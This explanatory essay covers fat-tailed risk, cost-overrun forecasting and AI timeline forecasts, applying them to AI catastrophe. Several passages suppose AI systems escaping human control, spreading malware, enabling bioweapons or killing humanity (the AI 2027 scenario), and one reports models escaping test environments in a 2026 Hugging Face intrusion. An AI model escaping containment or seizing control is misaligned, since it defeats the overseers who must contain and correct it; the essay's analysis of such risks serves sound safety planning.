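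In practice the two sides were closer than this suggests. Both favoured cheap measures such as masks and accepted that lockdowns could make sense early on, when uncertainty was greatest. Ioannidis and colleagues thought better data should then change the policy, but Taleb and colleagues thought the tail stays just as fat even when the scale of a pandemic becomes clearer.

They also quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman's comment that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". Later evaluations support this. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming that case numbers would not change. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined 9.7 million forecasts that came with ranges. During the growth phases of three waves, fewer than half of the outcomes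 fell inside ranges that should have contained 95% of them. So the remedy that Ioannidis and colleagues proposed worked worst when cases were rising fastest. The death toll also kept growing after June 2020, by which time they had counted about 450,000 deaths. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

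### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Pandemics at least have a historical record. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what cost-benefit analysis should do about a climate catastrophe whose probability nobody can learn from experience. His answer, the "dismal theorem", appears in Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The argument has four steps:

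1. Let *C* be future consumption, with today's consumption equal to 1. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less, and economists usually set its value at C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much after consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much after it has fallen by 99%.
2. Suppose that the logarithm of *C* follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation. Deep falls are then so unlikely that the average value of an extra future unit is finite.
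3. Nobody knows the standard deviation. Analysts have to infer it from a limited number of observations, so they must average over all the values it might have. This turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails. With ten observations, a fall of six standard deviations has a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a billion under the bell curve.
4. Further out in the tail, the probability declines only as a power of the size of the fall, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The growth in value always wins, so the average is infinite, however many observations the analysts have.

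Taken literally, this means that society should give up nearly all its income to make a catastrophe slightly less likely. Weitzman did not take it literally, and put a floor under consumption to represent the end of civilization. He set the floor using the value society places on civilization, measured by how much it would pay to reduce the chance of reaching the floor. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, a rough figure for the value of an individual life, the floor is 1% of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. A floor makes the average finite, but the average still grows without limit as the value placed on civilization rises.

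### What happens when harm has a limit

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2010) argued that the formula for the value of consumption fails when consumption is near zero. If the value of an extra unit really had no limit there, society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting the Earth were one in 10^1,000,000. He also noted that the theorem does not compare policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect the choice of policy, however much they add to the expected harm.

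Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in economic collapses, using data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. In his simplified version of the theorem, consumption has a Pareto tail, and the average is finite if the tail exponent is greater than η. (Nordhaus's draft sets this threshold one too low because it confuses the exponent of the tail with the exponent of the probability density.) Economists often take η to be about 2. The exponent for all large declines was 4.2, well above that, but for declines of more than 70% it was 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. The data therefore provide no positive evidence of a tail fat enough for the theorem, but they don't rule one out for the worst collapses. These were also collapses of single countries, which could still trade with the rest of the world.

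*Testing the dismal theorem* looked for the same thing in three widely used models of climate and the economy, and also found mixed results. Two did not support the theorem, while the third did when run with low discount rates, which give future harm nearly as much weight as present harm.

Pindyck (2010) showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a fat one. His deliberately crude model compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. As temperature rises, consumption falls and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises until it reaches a cap. The table shows the average value of an extra unit relative to its value today, calculated from his formulas with η equal to 2. The last two rows use Weitzman's floors.

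| Consumption at which the cap applies | Thin tail: value of an extra unit | Fat tail: value of an extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of today's | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |

If the cap applies early, the thin tail gives the higher value, because the fat-tailed distribution has less probability at moderate temperatures. Lower caps barely change the thin-tailed value but multiply the fat-tailed one. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) had already replied to an earlier version of Nordhaus's objections that analysts can easily remove the infinity, but the answer then depends on a limit they have little basis for choosing.

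Pindyck also objects that the precautionary argument could commit society to spending more than its income. If there were twelve possible catastrophes, and society would pay 10% of its income to avoid each one considered alone, the total would be 120% of its income. A planner who applies the argument to one catastrophe has to explain why it doesn't apply equally to the other eleven. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

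### Should harm from AI have a fat tail?

In his 2010 draft, Nordhaus listed "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids, earthquakes and financial meltdowns as tail events that deserve attention. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate α, so the case for a fat tail depends on how the harm might grow.

Self-spreading attacks are the clearest candidate for fat-tailed losses. Taleb and colleagues show that when a growth rate follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the growing quantity follows a power law. Similar mathematics applies to an attack that spreads until somebody stops it. Suppose that AI-driven malware doubles the number of infected machines every hour, and that defenders have a constant chance of stopping it in any given hour. If they take one hour on average, the number infected has a Pareto tail with an α of 1.44, and the chance of reaching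 10,000 machines is about 1 in 590,000. If they take two hours on average, α falls to 0.72 and the chance rises to about 1 in 770.

Small differences in response time can therefore matter a great deal. But the example assumes that a large outbreak is no easier to stop than a small one. If defenders notice large outbreaks sooner, the tail is thinner. Every attack also eventually runs out of vulnerable machines, which limits its size.

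Many copies of one model could also fail together. Suppose a million copies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of making an error that costs $1,000. If the errors are independent, the loss is close to $1 million every day. If a shared flaw makes all the copies fail at once or not at all, the average loss is the same, but one day in a thousand costs $1 billion. That could ruin a company, but the loss can't exceed $1 billion a day. A shared flaw alone wouldn't produce a Pareto tail. The number of copies affected, or the damage each one does, would also have to vary over many orders of magnitude.

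*Dark Speculation* discusses another route, in which an AI system helps someone make and use a biological weapon. If the weapon were contagious, the distribution of harm would probably have much the same tail as that of other epidemics. AI might then mainly change how often such events begin, unless it also made the pathogens more dangerous.

Permanent loss of human control fits this framework less well, because it would be a single extreme outcome instead of a loss that comes in many sizes. Its probability, and whether anyone can reduce it, matter more than any exponent. As Pindyck says of climate change, even a small chance of catastrophe can justify action without a fat tail, if the benefit of averting it is large enough. Taleb and colleagues argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for harm that nobody can recover from, just as it is for Russian roulette. But they restrict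 their argument to systemic risks that multiply, and people who doubt that AI could escape human control would not count AI among them.

The strongest reason for doubt is that there is no loss data for AI catastrophes. Researchers can fit a tail to cost overruns on IT projects because many projects have already gone wrong. They have data on 72 epidemics over more than two thousand years, and still disagree about whether the mean death toll is finite. *Dark Speculation* contrasts AI with medicine, where regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and what it costs. Medicine took over a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make such harms countable.

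Without data, the choice of model can determine the estimated chance of an extreme loss. *Dark Speculation* uses an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, for each loss in its simplest insurance model, though it notes that more complicated models are possible. Suppose two insurers both expect losses from AI incidents to average 11, and neither has evidence that could show the other's model to be wrong. One assumes an exponential distribution and puts the chance of a loss above 1,000 at less than one in 10^39. The other assumes a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.1 and puts it at about 1 in 2,000.

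Insurers sometimes estimate losses that have no precedent. A US government programme asked them to calculate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* proposes scenario exercises that would extend this approach to AI. Each exercise gives the size of one possible loss, but to estimate α, analysts would need many scenarios with losses of very different sizes, and a credible probability for each.

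## Can the record of past projects correct a plan?

Nobody has loss data for AI catastrophes, but the owners of thousands of roads, railways and computer systems have recorded their expected and actual costs. A planner can use those records to correct an estimate without imagining everything that might go wrong.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway. The work took eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

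The expert had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, but hadn't used it. Lovallo and Kahneman (2003) blame such errors on the inside view, which builds a forecast from the plan's details. The outside view leaves out those details and bases the forecast on how similar projects turned out. Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that neglecting such evidence was perhaps the major source of forecasting error. All three points of a three-point estimate usually come from the inside view. The most pessimistic member of the curriculum team estimated 30 months, less than half the time the fastest comparable team had needed.

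### Reading a budget off the record

Bent Flyvbjerg, a specialist in large projects who later became a professor at Oxford, turned the outside view into a working method called reference class forecasting:

1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. Twenty or thirty are enough to start with.
2. Work out how far each one overran its estimate, and put the overruns in order of size.
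3. Decide what chance of an overrun is acceptable, and read off the matching percentile.
4. Add that percentage to the new project's estimate, and change it only if there is hard evidence that the project is more or less risky than its class.

In 2004 Flyvbjerg helped to prepare figures for the British transport department on how much to add to railway cost estimates: 40% at the 50th percentile, 57% at the 80th and 68% at the 90th. A promoter with a £300 million estimate would therefore budget £420 million for an even chance of staying within budget, £471 million for an 80% chance and £504 million for a 90% chance. The 50th percentile suits a funder with many projects, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others, but a funder with a single project and no further money needs a higher percentile.

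A forecaster can use past outcomes to estimate an overrun without predicting its cause. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, points out that these outcomes also reflect risks that nobody had identified in advance. The Navy's definition of a pessimistic time left out such risks, but a reference class includes those that have already happened to a project in the class.

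### The typical project and the ruinous one

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2013), in *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think*, analysed 1,471 information technology projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. That figure describes neither the one project in six that overran by 200% on average nor the rest. The large overruns alone add 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average.

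*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with usable cost comparisons for 4,677. The median project cost what its owner had estimated, and underruns were about as common as overruns, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. The estimates were typically "most likely" figures with little contingency, so the base cases described a typical project well. A reference class forecast at the 50th percentile would have left them unchanged.

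They fitted a Pareto distribution to the tail, the 495 projects (about one in nine) that cost more than twice their estimate. The exponent α in the formula given earlier is 1.3. (The paper prints 2.3 because it uses the exponent of the probability density.) On the fitted curve, projects in the tail cost 8.7 times their estimate on average and account for about half of the overall average of 1.8. Beyond ten times the estimate, the actual tail is even fatter than the curve.

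The largest overrun relative to budget was on a small workflow software project, which the owner budgeted at $1,500 and which cost $425,000. Most companies could absorb that loss, but the same ratio on a large system would ruin them. The study found no significant difference between the tails of small, medium and large projects.

The proposed cause is that the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so trouble in one part spreads. The researchers simulated a system of 300 components, each costing one unit. About half had no dependents, while one had 75 and another had 25. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component overran by up to 280 units, and the same overrun spread to the components that depended on it, then to the components that depended on those. The distribution of total costs had a tail similar to that of a Pareto distribution.

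This shows only that dependence could produce such a tail. The simulated tail began at about 29 times the budget, whereas the real one begins at twice the budget. The researchers also took the limit of 280 from the worst case in their own data, and they acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on real projects.

*Regression to the Tail* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn, 2020) compares average overruns across several types of project. The table combines its figures with the IT results and the railway, road and bridge data from 2006. The transport, dam and Olympic figures exclude inflation.

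| Type of project | Average overrun | Median overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20% | 15% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 23% |
| Rail | 45% | 40% |
| IT (4,677 projects) | 80% | 0% |
| Very large dams | 90% | not given |
| Olympic Games | 172% | 118% |

The averages are less reliable than the medians. For IT alone, Flyvbjerg's group has published average cost overruns of 27%, 80% and 107%. The samples contain different kinds of project, but with a tail exponent as low as 1.3, their averages would differ even if the projects were alike.

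### Regression to the tail

Francis Galton noticed that very tall parents tend to have children who are closer to average height. This is regression to the mean, and a planner who relies on it treats an extreme overrun as bad luck that the next project probably won't repeat. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argue that when outcomes are fat-tailed, planners should instead expect "regression to the tail", meaning that sooner or later an event will be more extreme than any before it.

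The worst outcome on record can be exceeded under thin tails too, as long as outcomes have no upper limit. If 20 projects are independent and follow the same continuous distribution, the chance that the last one sets a new record is 1 in 20, whatever the shape of the tail. The shape determines how far the new record exceeds the old one. Under a bell curve, if the old record is four standard deviations above the mean, the new one is on average about 4.2 above it. Under a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.3, the new record is on average 4.3 times the old one, and half the time it is at least 1.7 times as large. A planner who budgets for the worst case on record will therefore be slightly short under the bell curve when the record is broken, and may be bankrupt under the Pareto tail.

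Researchers could find both estimated and actual costs for only 19 Olympic Games since 1960. All 19 went over budget, by between 2% for Beijing in 2008 and 720% for Montreal in 1976, which took 30 years to pay off its debt. Both a lognormal and a Pareto curve fit these overruns, and statistical tests did not show which fit better. But the fitted lognormal puts the chance that a Games costs ten times its estimate at about 1 in 300, while the simpler of two fitted Pareto curves puts it at about 1 in 16. The estimated true average overrun ranges from about 170% to 750%, depending on the curve. The 19 outcomes are enough to show that the budgets are too low, but they provide little information about the worst case.

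The paper traces the tail to the way cities take on the Games. A host can't move the opening date or easily withdraw, must guarantee to cover any overrun, and has usually never done anything similar. Larger reserves would help, but the paper also recommends that organisers change these conditions, which it calls cutting the tail. As an example of a planner who went beyond the record, it cites Harold Hurst, who studied the water levels of the Nile. He raised the planned wall of the Aswan High Dam far above what conventional forecasts required, to allow for extremes he had never observed, rather than trying to forecast the exact maximum water level.

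### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the British uplifts was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed plans for Line 2 of a tram network in Edinburgh. The promoter, a council-owned company called tie, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, making about £320 million. Using the uplifts for railways, Arup estimated £357 million at the 50th percentile and £400 million at the 80th. It concluded that the promoter's estimate was optimistic, and thought even its own figures were probably low because the plans were at such an early stage.

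The city then concentrated on a line from the airport to Newhaven, and the correction gradually disappeared. In 2005 tie classified the tram as "standard civil engineering". According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), the data behind that category came from three road projects. The uplift for that category was 44%, but tie cut it to 24%, arguing that it was making progress in managing 237 identified risks. tie said it was more than 95% certain to stay within the available funding, but the railway data implied a 20% chance of exceeding it.

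The choice of class was more than an innocent technical mistake. Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21* records tie's risk manager saying that the allowance for a riskier category "would just compromise the deliverability of the system". Flyvbjerg had warned in 2006 that cities competing for public money have no incentive to correct their own forecasts. A method that lets the promoter choose the class does not solve that problem.

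By the final business case of December 2007, tie had dropped the uplift. It relied instead on a Monte Carlo simulation built from its own probability and three-point cost estimate for each risk. It set its reserve at the 90th percentile of the result and argued that this was stricter than the usual practice of adding an uplift to the 80th. The inquiry rejected the argument because a high percentile is still too low if the distribution is too narrow. For example, tie reserved just under £11.5 million for moving pipes and cables, and that work overran by about £50 million. In early 2008, tie also moved from the 90th percentile to the 80th without drawing the council's attention to the change.

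The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 24* calculates the tram's final cost. The table compares that cost with what the 2004 railway uplifts would have given if tie had applied them to its 2007 base estimate of £449 million.

| | £ million |
|---|---|
| Business case, with tie's own risk reserve | 498 |
| Funding available | 545 |
| Base estimate + 40% (50th percentile) | 629 |
| Base estimate + 57% (80th percentile) | 705 |
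| Base estimate + 80% (95th percentile) | 808 |
| Final cost of a shortened line, ending at York Place | 836 |
| Estimated cost of the whole line to Newhaven | 1,043 |

The reference class would have helped councillors make their most important decision. Even its 50th percentile was well above the available funding, so they would have known before signing that they probably couldn't afford the line. They might then have shortened the line, renegotiated the contract or stopped the project.

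It would still have fallen short as a budget. The shortened line cost more than the 95th-percentile estimate for the whole line, although this comparison is a little unfair to the method because the uplifts exclude inflation and the final cost includes about £26 million for borrowing. A budget based on the official 2006 guidance would have fallen much further short, since the guidance recommended an uplift of only 6% for projects at this stage. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that this uplift was too small.

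Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the tram's overrun, after inflation, at 52%. This was an ordinary failure among the 63 light-rail projects in their data. The outliers, 6% of those projects, overran by at least 143%. A budget set at the 80th percentile gives no information about these outliers, and the inquiry thought councillors had missed this.

Under the same 2006 guidance, transport planners were to ignore catastrophic risks. That may be sensible for a tram, since Flyvbjerg and Budzier say that extreme overruns typically come from several ordinary problems at once rather than from a terrorist attack or an epidemic. But a planner who applied the rule to AI would exclude the outcomes in dispute.

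Edinburgh later used the method again, for the extension to Newhaven. Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecast for the for York Place to Newhaven Project*, which Flyvbjerg supervised, started with 152 light-rail projects worldwide. The analysts tested whether region, length, date or type affected overruns. Only type did, with new lines overrunning more than extensions, so they kept only 89 extensions. This gave uplifts of 17% at the 50th percentile, 57% at the 80th and 104% at the 95th. The project's 26% reserve corresponded to about the 61st percentile. The analysts advised that reducing the risk of an extreme overrun was often a better use of money than enlarging the reserve, because each further increase in certainty costs more than the last.

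### Where to start counting, and whom to count

Two construction researchers, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, dispute much of this evidence. They argue that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from too early a date and that his samples do not represent projects in general. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes an underlying disagreement about what causes overruns. Flyvbjerg attributes them mainly to optimism and deception, while Love puts more weight on the content of the project and on changes to its scope as it develops. If a city adds three stations to a tram line, for example, the extra cost may come from the decision to build a larger system rather than from optimism or deception in the original estimate.

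The choice of starting date can turn a cost overrun into an underrun. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) split each project at the start of construction. Estimated costs rose by an average of 19.7% between the formal decision to build and that point, but the projects then came in 4.5% below the newer estimate. Someone who measured only from the start of construction would conclude that Dutch planners overestimate costs.

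Flyvbjerg had met this objection before, from the managers of two large Scandinavian bridge and tunnel links, who wanted him to use a later budget that included design changes approved by politicians. In *Megaprojects and Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003) replied that the accepted international standard is the estimate at the time of the decision to build. The later budget is fairer for judging the managers, but the earlier estimate is the right one for correcting a plan, because it is the only one the people deciding have. They need to know how much such estimates tend to grow for any reason, including changes of mind.

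The objection about samples is harder to answer. For the 2022 IT study, the researchers asked 367 firms for data and 29 agreed, though US government agencies supplied data on about half of the projects in response to freedom of information requests. The researchers reply that firms which track and share their results are probably better managed than the rest, so the true overruns are likely to be worse. They also had to leave out cancelled projects, which would have made the record look even worse. Both points are plausible, but they suggest only the direction of the error, not its size. Since much of the evidence comes from one group's databases, independent samples would be very useful.

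### Which class does AI belong to?

Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing a class as involving "both art and science". The Edinburgh analysts could rely mostly on science because they had 152 outcomes with which to test what mattered. Nobody has a set of outcomes that would show which past technologies AI resembles in its capacity for catastrophe.

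IT projects are a reasonable reference class for costs and delays, including delays to safety work. The 2022 study had schedule data for 962 IT projects. On its fitted curve, about a quarter of the projects that ran at least 8% late took more than twice as long as planned. If an AI company plans to finish a monitoring system before it trains a more capable model, its plan should therefore cover what to do with the model if the monitoring system takes twice as long.

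The same class is nearly useless for estimating the chance of mass deaths. The researchers collected costs, schedules, effort and benefits, and did not record deaths. Suppose, though, that none of the 4,677 projects caused a catastrophe. A planner might prefer a class of the company's own model releases, say 50 of them, all without a catastrophe. Somebody who expects AI disasters to spread and multiply might choose the 72 epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's record. Each class gives a different answer:

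| Reference class | Cases | Catastrophes | Chance per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT projects | 4,677 | none (assumed) | up to 1 in 1,560 |
| One company's model releases (invented) | 50 | none | up to 1 in 17 |
| Epidemics that killed over 1,000 people | 72 | about 25, each with over 200,000 deaths | about 1 in 3 |

The first two figures are upper limits. If each release had a 1 in 17 chance of causing a catastrophe, a company would still get through 50 releases without one about one time in twenty. Statisticians conventionally reject any higher chance per release, because it would make such a record even less likely. The true chance could be far lower, even negligible, but a record of 50 releases can't establish that.

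To get a single estimate instead of a limit, the planner has to assume something about the risk before looking at the record. A rule from the mathematician Laplace assumes that every possible rate is equally likely. After *n* cases without a catastrophe, it gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next case, or 1 in 52 for the releases. With so short a record, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption, so an engineer who started out thinking catastrophe very unlikely would get a much lower number from the same 50 releases.

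The reference class of epidemics includes only outbreaks that killed more than 1,000 people, so it can suggest how bad a disaster might become once it has started, but not how often AI development would start one. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors list pandemics and wars among the events that tend to have no stable average size. Grouping AI with these events assumes that its harms would grow in a similar way.

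A sceptic could also use the class of past predictions that humanity was about to end, but that record would look the same whether the dangers had been imaginary or real. All of the predictions failed, and if one had come true, nobody would be here to count them. The problem is milder for disasters that leave survivors to record them.

In practice, a clean record of AI releases is weak evidence about the next model. Reference class forecasting assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, but AI developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last. Fifty releases of models that could not have caused a catastrophe provide no evidence about the safety of a model that could. The company would need to compare its newest model only with earlier models that had similar abilities and access, and there may be none.

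Lesser incidents can fill part of the gap. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's systems belongs in any record of models that escaped their test environments. A company could count such escapes per thousand test runs and see whether the rate rises with capability. A planner can use that rate to correct an optimistic estimate. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe would also require knowing what fraction of escapes become catastrophes, and a handful of escapes without a catastrophe puts almost no limit on that fraction.

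## What is lost when a forecast of advanced AI is reduced to one year?

Safety work has to be ready before AI systems become dangerous. If that is fifteen years away, researchers have time to build a new field, but if it is two, they will have to use existing methods. Forecasters extrapolate trends in AI to estimate the date, because the record of past technologies doesn't give it, and they arrive at wide probability distributions. By the time a forecast reaches a newspaper or a minister, it has often been reduced to a single year.

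The best-documented example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, produced it. The scenario describes AI systems that automate coding in early 2027, speed up their own development, and within about a year become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. It has one ending in which they kill almost everyone in 2030 and another in which their developers slow down for a few months and manage to make them safe. US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

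### Where the year came from

When the team started writing in early 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, but 2027 was still his mode. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story to make it more readable, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team also kept the year because it "would be annoying to change".

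The other authors had later medians. Eli Lifland, who did much of the forecasting, had 2031. Alexander therefore suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was about an 80% chance of slower progress. The most likely year can easily come that early in a distribution with a long right tail. But a reader who saw only the title could not tell whether 2027 was the team's mode, median or 20th percentile. The authors explained the difference in a footnote and added a plainer statement to the introduction in November 2025.

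AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding in 2032 when every input was at its median, compared with 2027 to 2028 for the team's old model. Several newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for the end of humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with the "early 2030s" for autonomous coding and gave 2034 for superintelligence. It did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected a later date.

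The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the newspapers had compared an old mode with a new result based on median inputs, and that some had attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from Lifland's inputs, which the model's website displayed by default. The team conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

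Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's for coding automation from 2030 to mid-2032. The team attributed most of the change to a better model of how AI speeds up AI research, and less of it to new evidence about AI itself, though Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario.

### Back to 2027

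The table shows the two men's median forecasts for AGI, as the AI Futures Project reconstructed them. Some of the earlier forecasts used slightly different definitions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The dates soon moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August his median was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Lifland's median in the same update was January 2030, with a 10th percentile less than three years earlier, in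 June 2027, and a 90th percentile four decades later, in October 2070.

Forecasts of advanced AI changed sharply in November 2026. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The size of the acceleration is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

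All the authors now think an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, so they describe what a pause would have to prevent and don't predict whether one will happen.

A planner who followed the headlines would have started with 2027, switched to the early 2030s in January 2026, and switched back in November. Using the whole distribution would have led to smaller changes. When newspapers reported the delay, Lifland still gave a 10% chance to full coding automation by mid-2027.

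In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline. But in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it even more. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

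### Median inputs and likely steps

A model of AI progress has many uncertain inputs, such as how fast computing power will grow. Setting every input to its median and running the model once gives a single date. A Monte Carlo simulation takes longer but gives a distribution of dates, and the median of that distribution can differ from the single-run date. In the December 2025 model, the single run gave 2032 for coding automation, while simulations with Lifland's inputs had a median of late 2030.

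Suppose that any one of three lines of research could produce a dangerous capability. The times they take are independent and lognormal, each with a median of 10 years and a log standard deviation of 0.9. The capability arrives when the fastest line succeeds, and the median time for that is 4.8 years. If the capability needed all three lines, the median would be 20.9 years, for the same reason that merge bias makes PERT schedules too short. A forecast that assumes each line takes its median time gives 10 years in both cases, so it can be far too late or far too early.

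Scenario writers can make a similar mistake by choosing the most likely outcome at every step. Suppose development has ten stages that must happen in order, each with a median duration of 4 months and a log standard deviation of 0.8. The most likely duration of each stage is then about 2.1 months, so a writer who uses that figure for every stage gets a total of 21 months. If the stages are independent, the most likely total is close to four years, and the chance of finishing within 21 months is below 1%. This is because a stage can finish only about two months sooner than its most likely duration, but it can take many months longer. Over ten stages, some long delays are almost certain, even though a long delay is not the most likely outcome for any one stage.

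Lifland discussed a version of this problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance of something extraordinary. A writer who always picks the most likely event will leave it out every month. But the chance of at least one such event is 63% over the story's timeline, which covers about 33 months up to the end of 2027. The team tried to avoid writing a future that was too normal, and Lifland thinks it should probably have included more surprises. But he acknowledged that critics can attack any particular surprise as far-fetched.

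This matters even more for catastrophes than for dates. A base case built by choosing the likely outcome at each step will never include a disaster that is unlikely at any single step, even if the disaster is more likely than not over the whole period. A planner who checks the steps one by one will find each of them reasonable.

### Broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that planners should use a broad distribution instead of choosing between "short" and "long" timelines. He reasons that informed people disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable, and that many of them have wide ranges themselves.

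Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, whom people usually place firmly in the short-timelines camp. Kokotajlo's distribution for AGI at the time peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of AGI arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. "Four years" would have stated the median correctly, but Ord thinks almost everyone would hear it as three to five years. They would miss the 10% chance that AGI was less than a year away and the 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away.

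Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to all later terms. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of choosing the wrong one. Ord's own distribution is broader still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years. It covers AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of science and technology.

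Ministers might take a range this wide as permission to pick whichever date suits them. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. Waiting for more certainty is no better, because it probably won't come until the events have begun, when only crude responses will be possible.

Ord recommends preparing for both early and late arrival. The world would be least prepared for an early arrival, so preparing for one deserves more effort than its probability alone would justify. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for that case. Specialists in AI risk, however, may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on an early date. They may be neglecting work that takes five years or more to have an effect, such as founding a research field or writing a book. Ord sees about a 1 in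 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

If advanced AI arrives late, plans that depend on today's leaders and technology could also be less useful. By 2035, other companies may lead the field, China may have overtaken the West in chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want.

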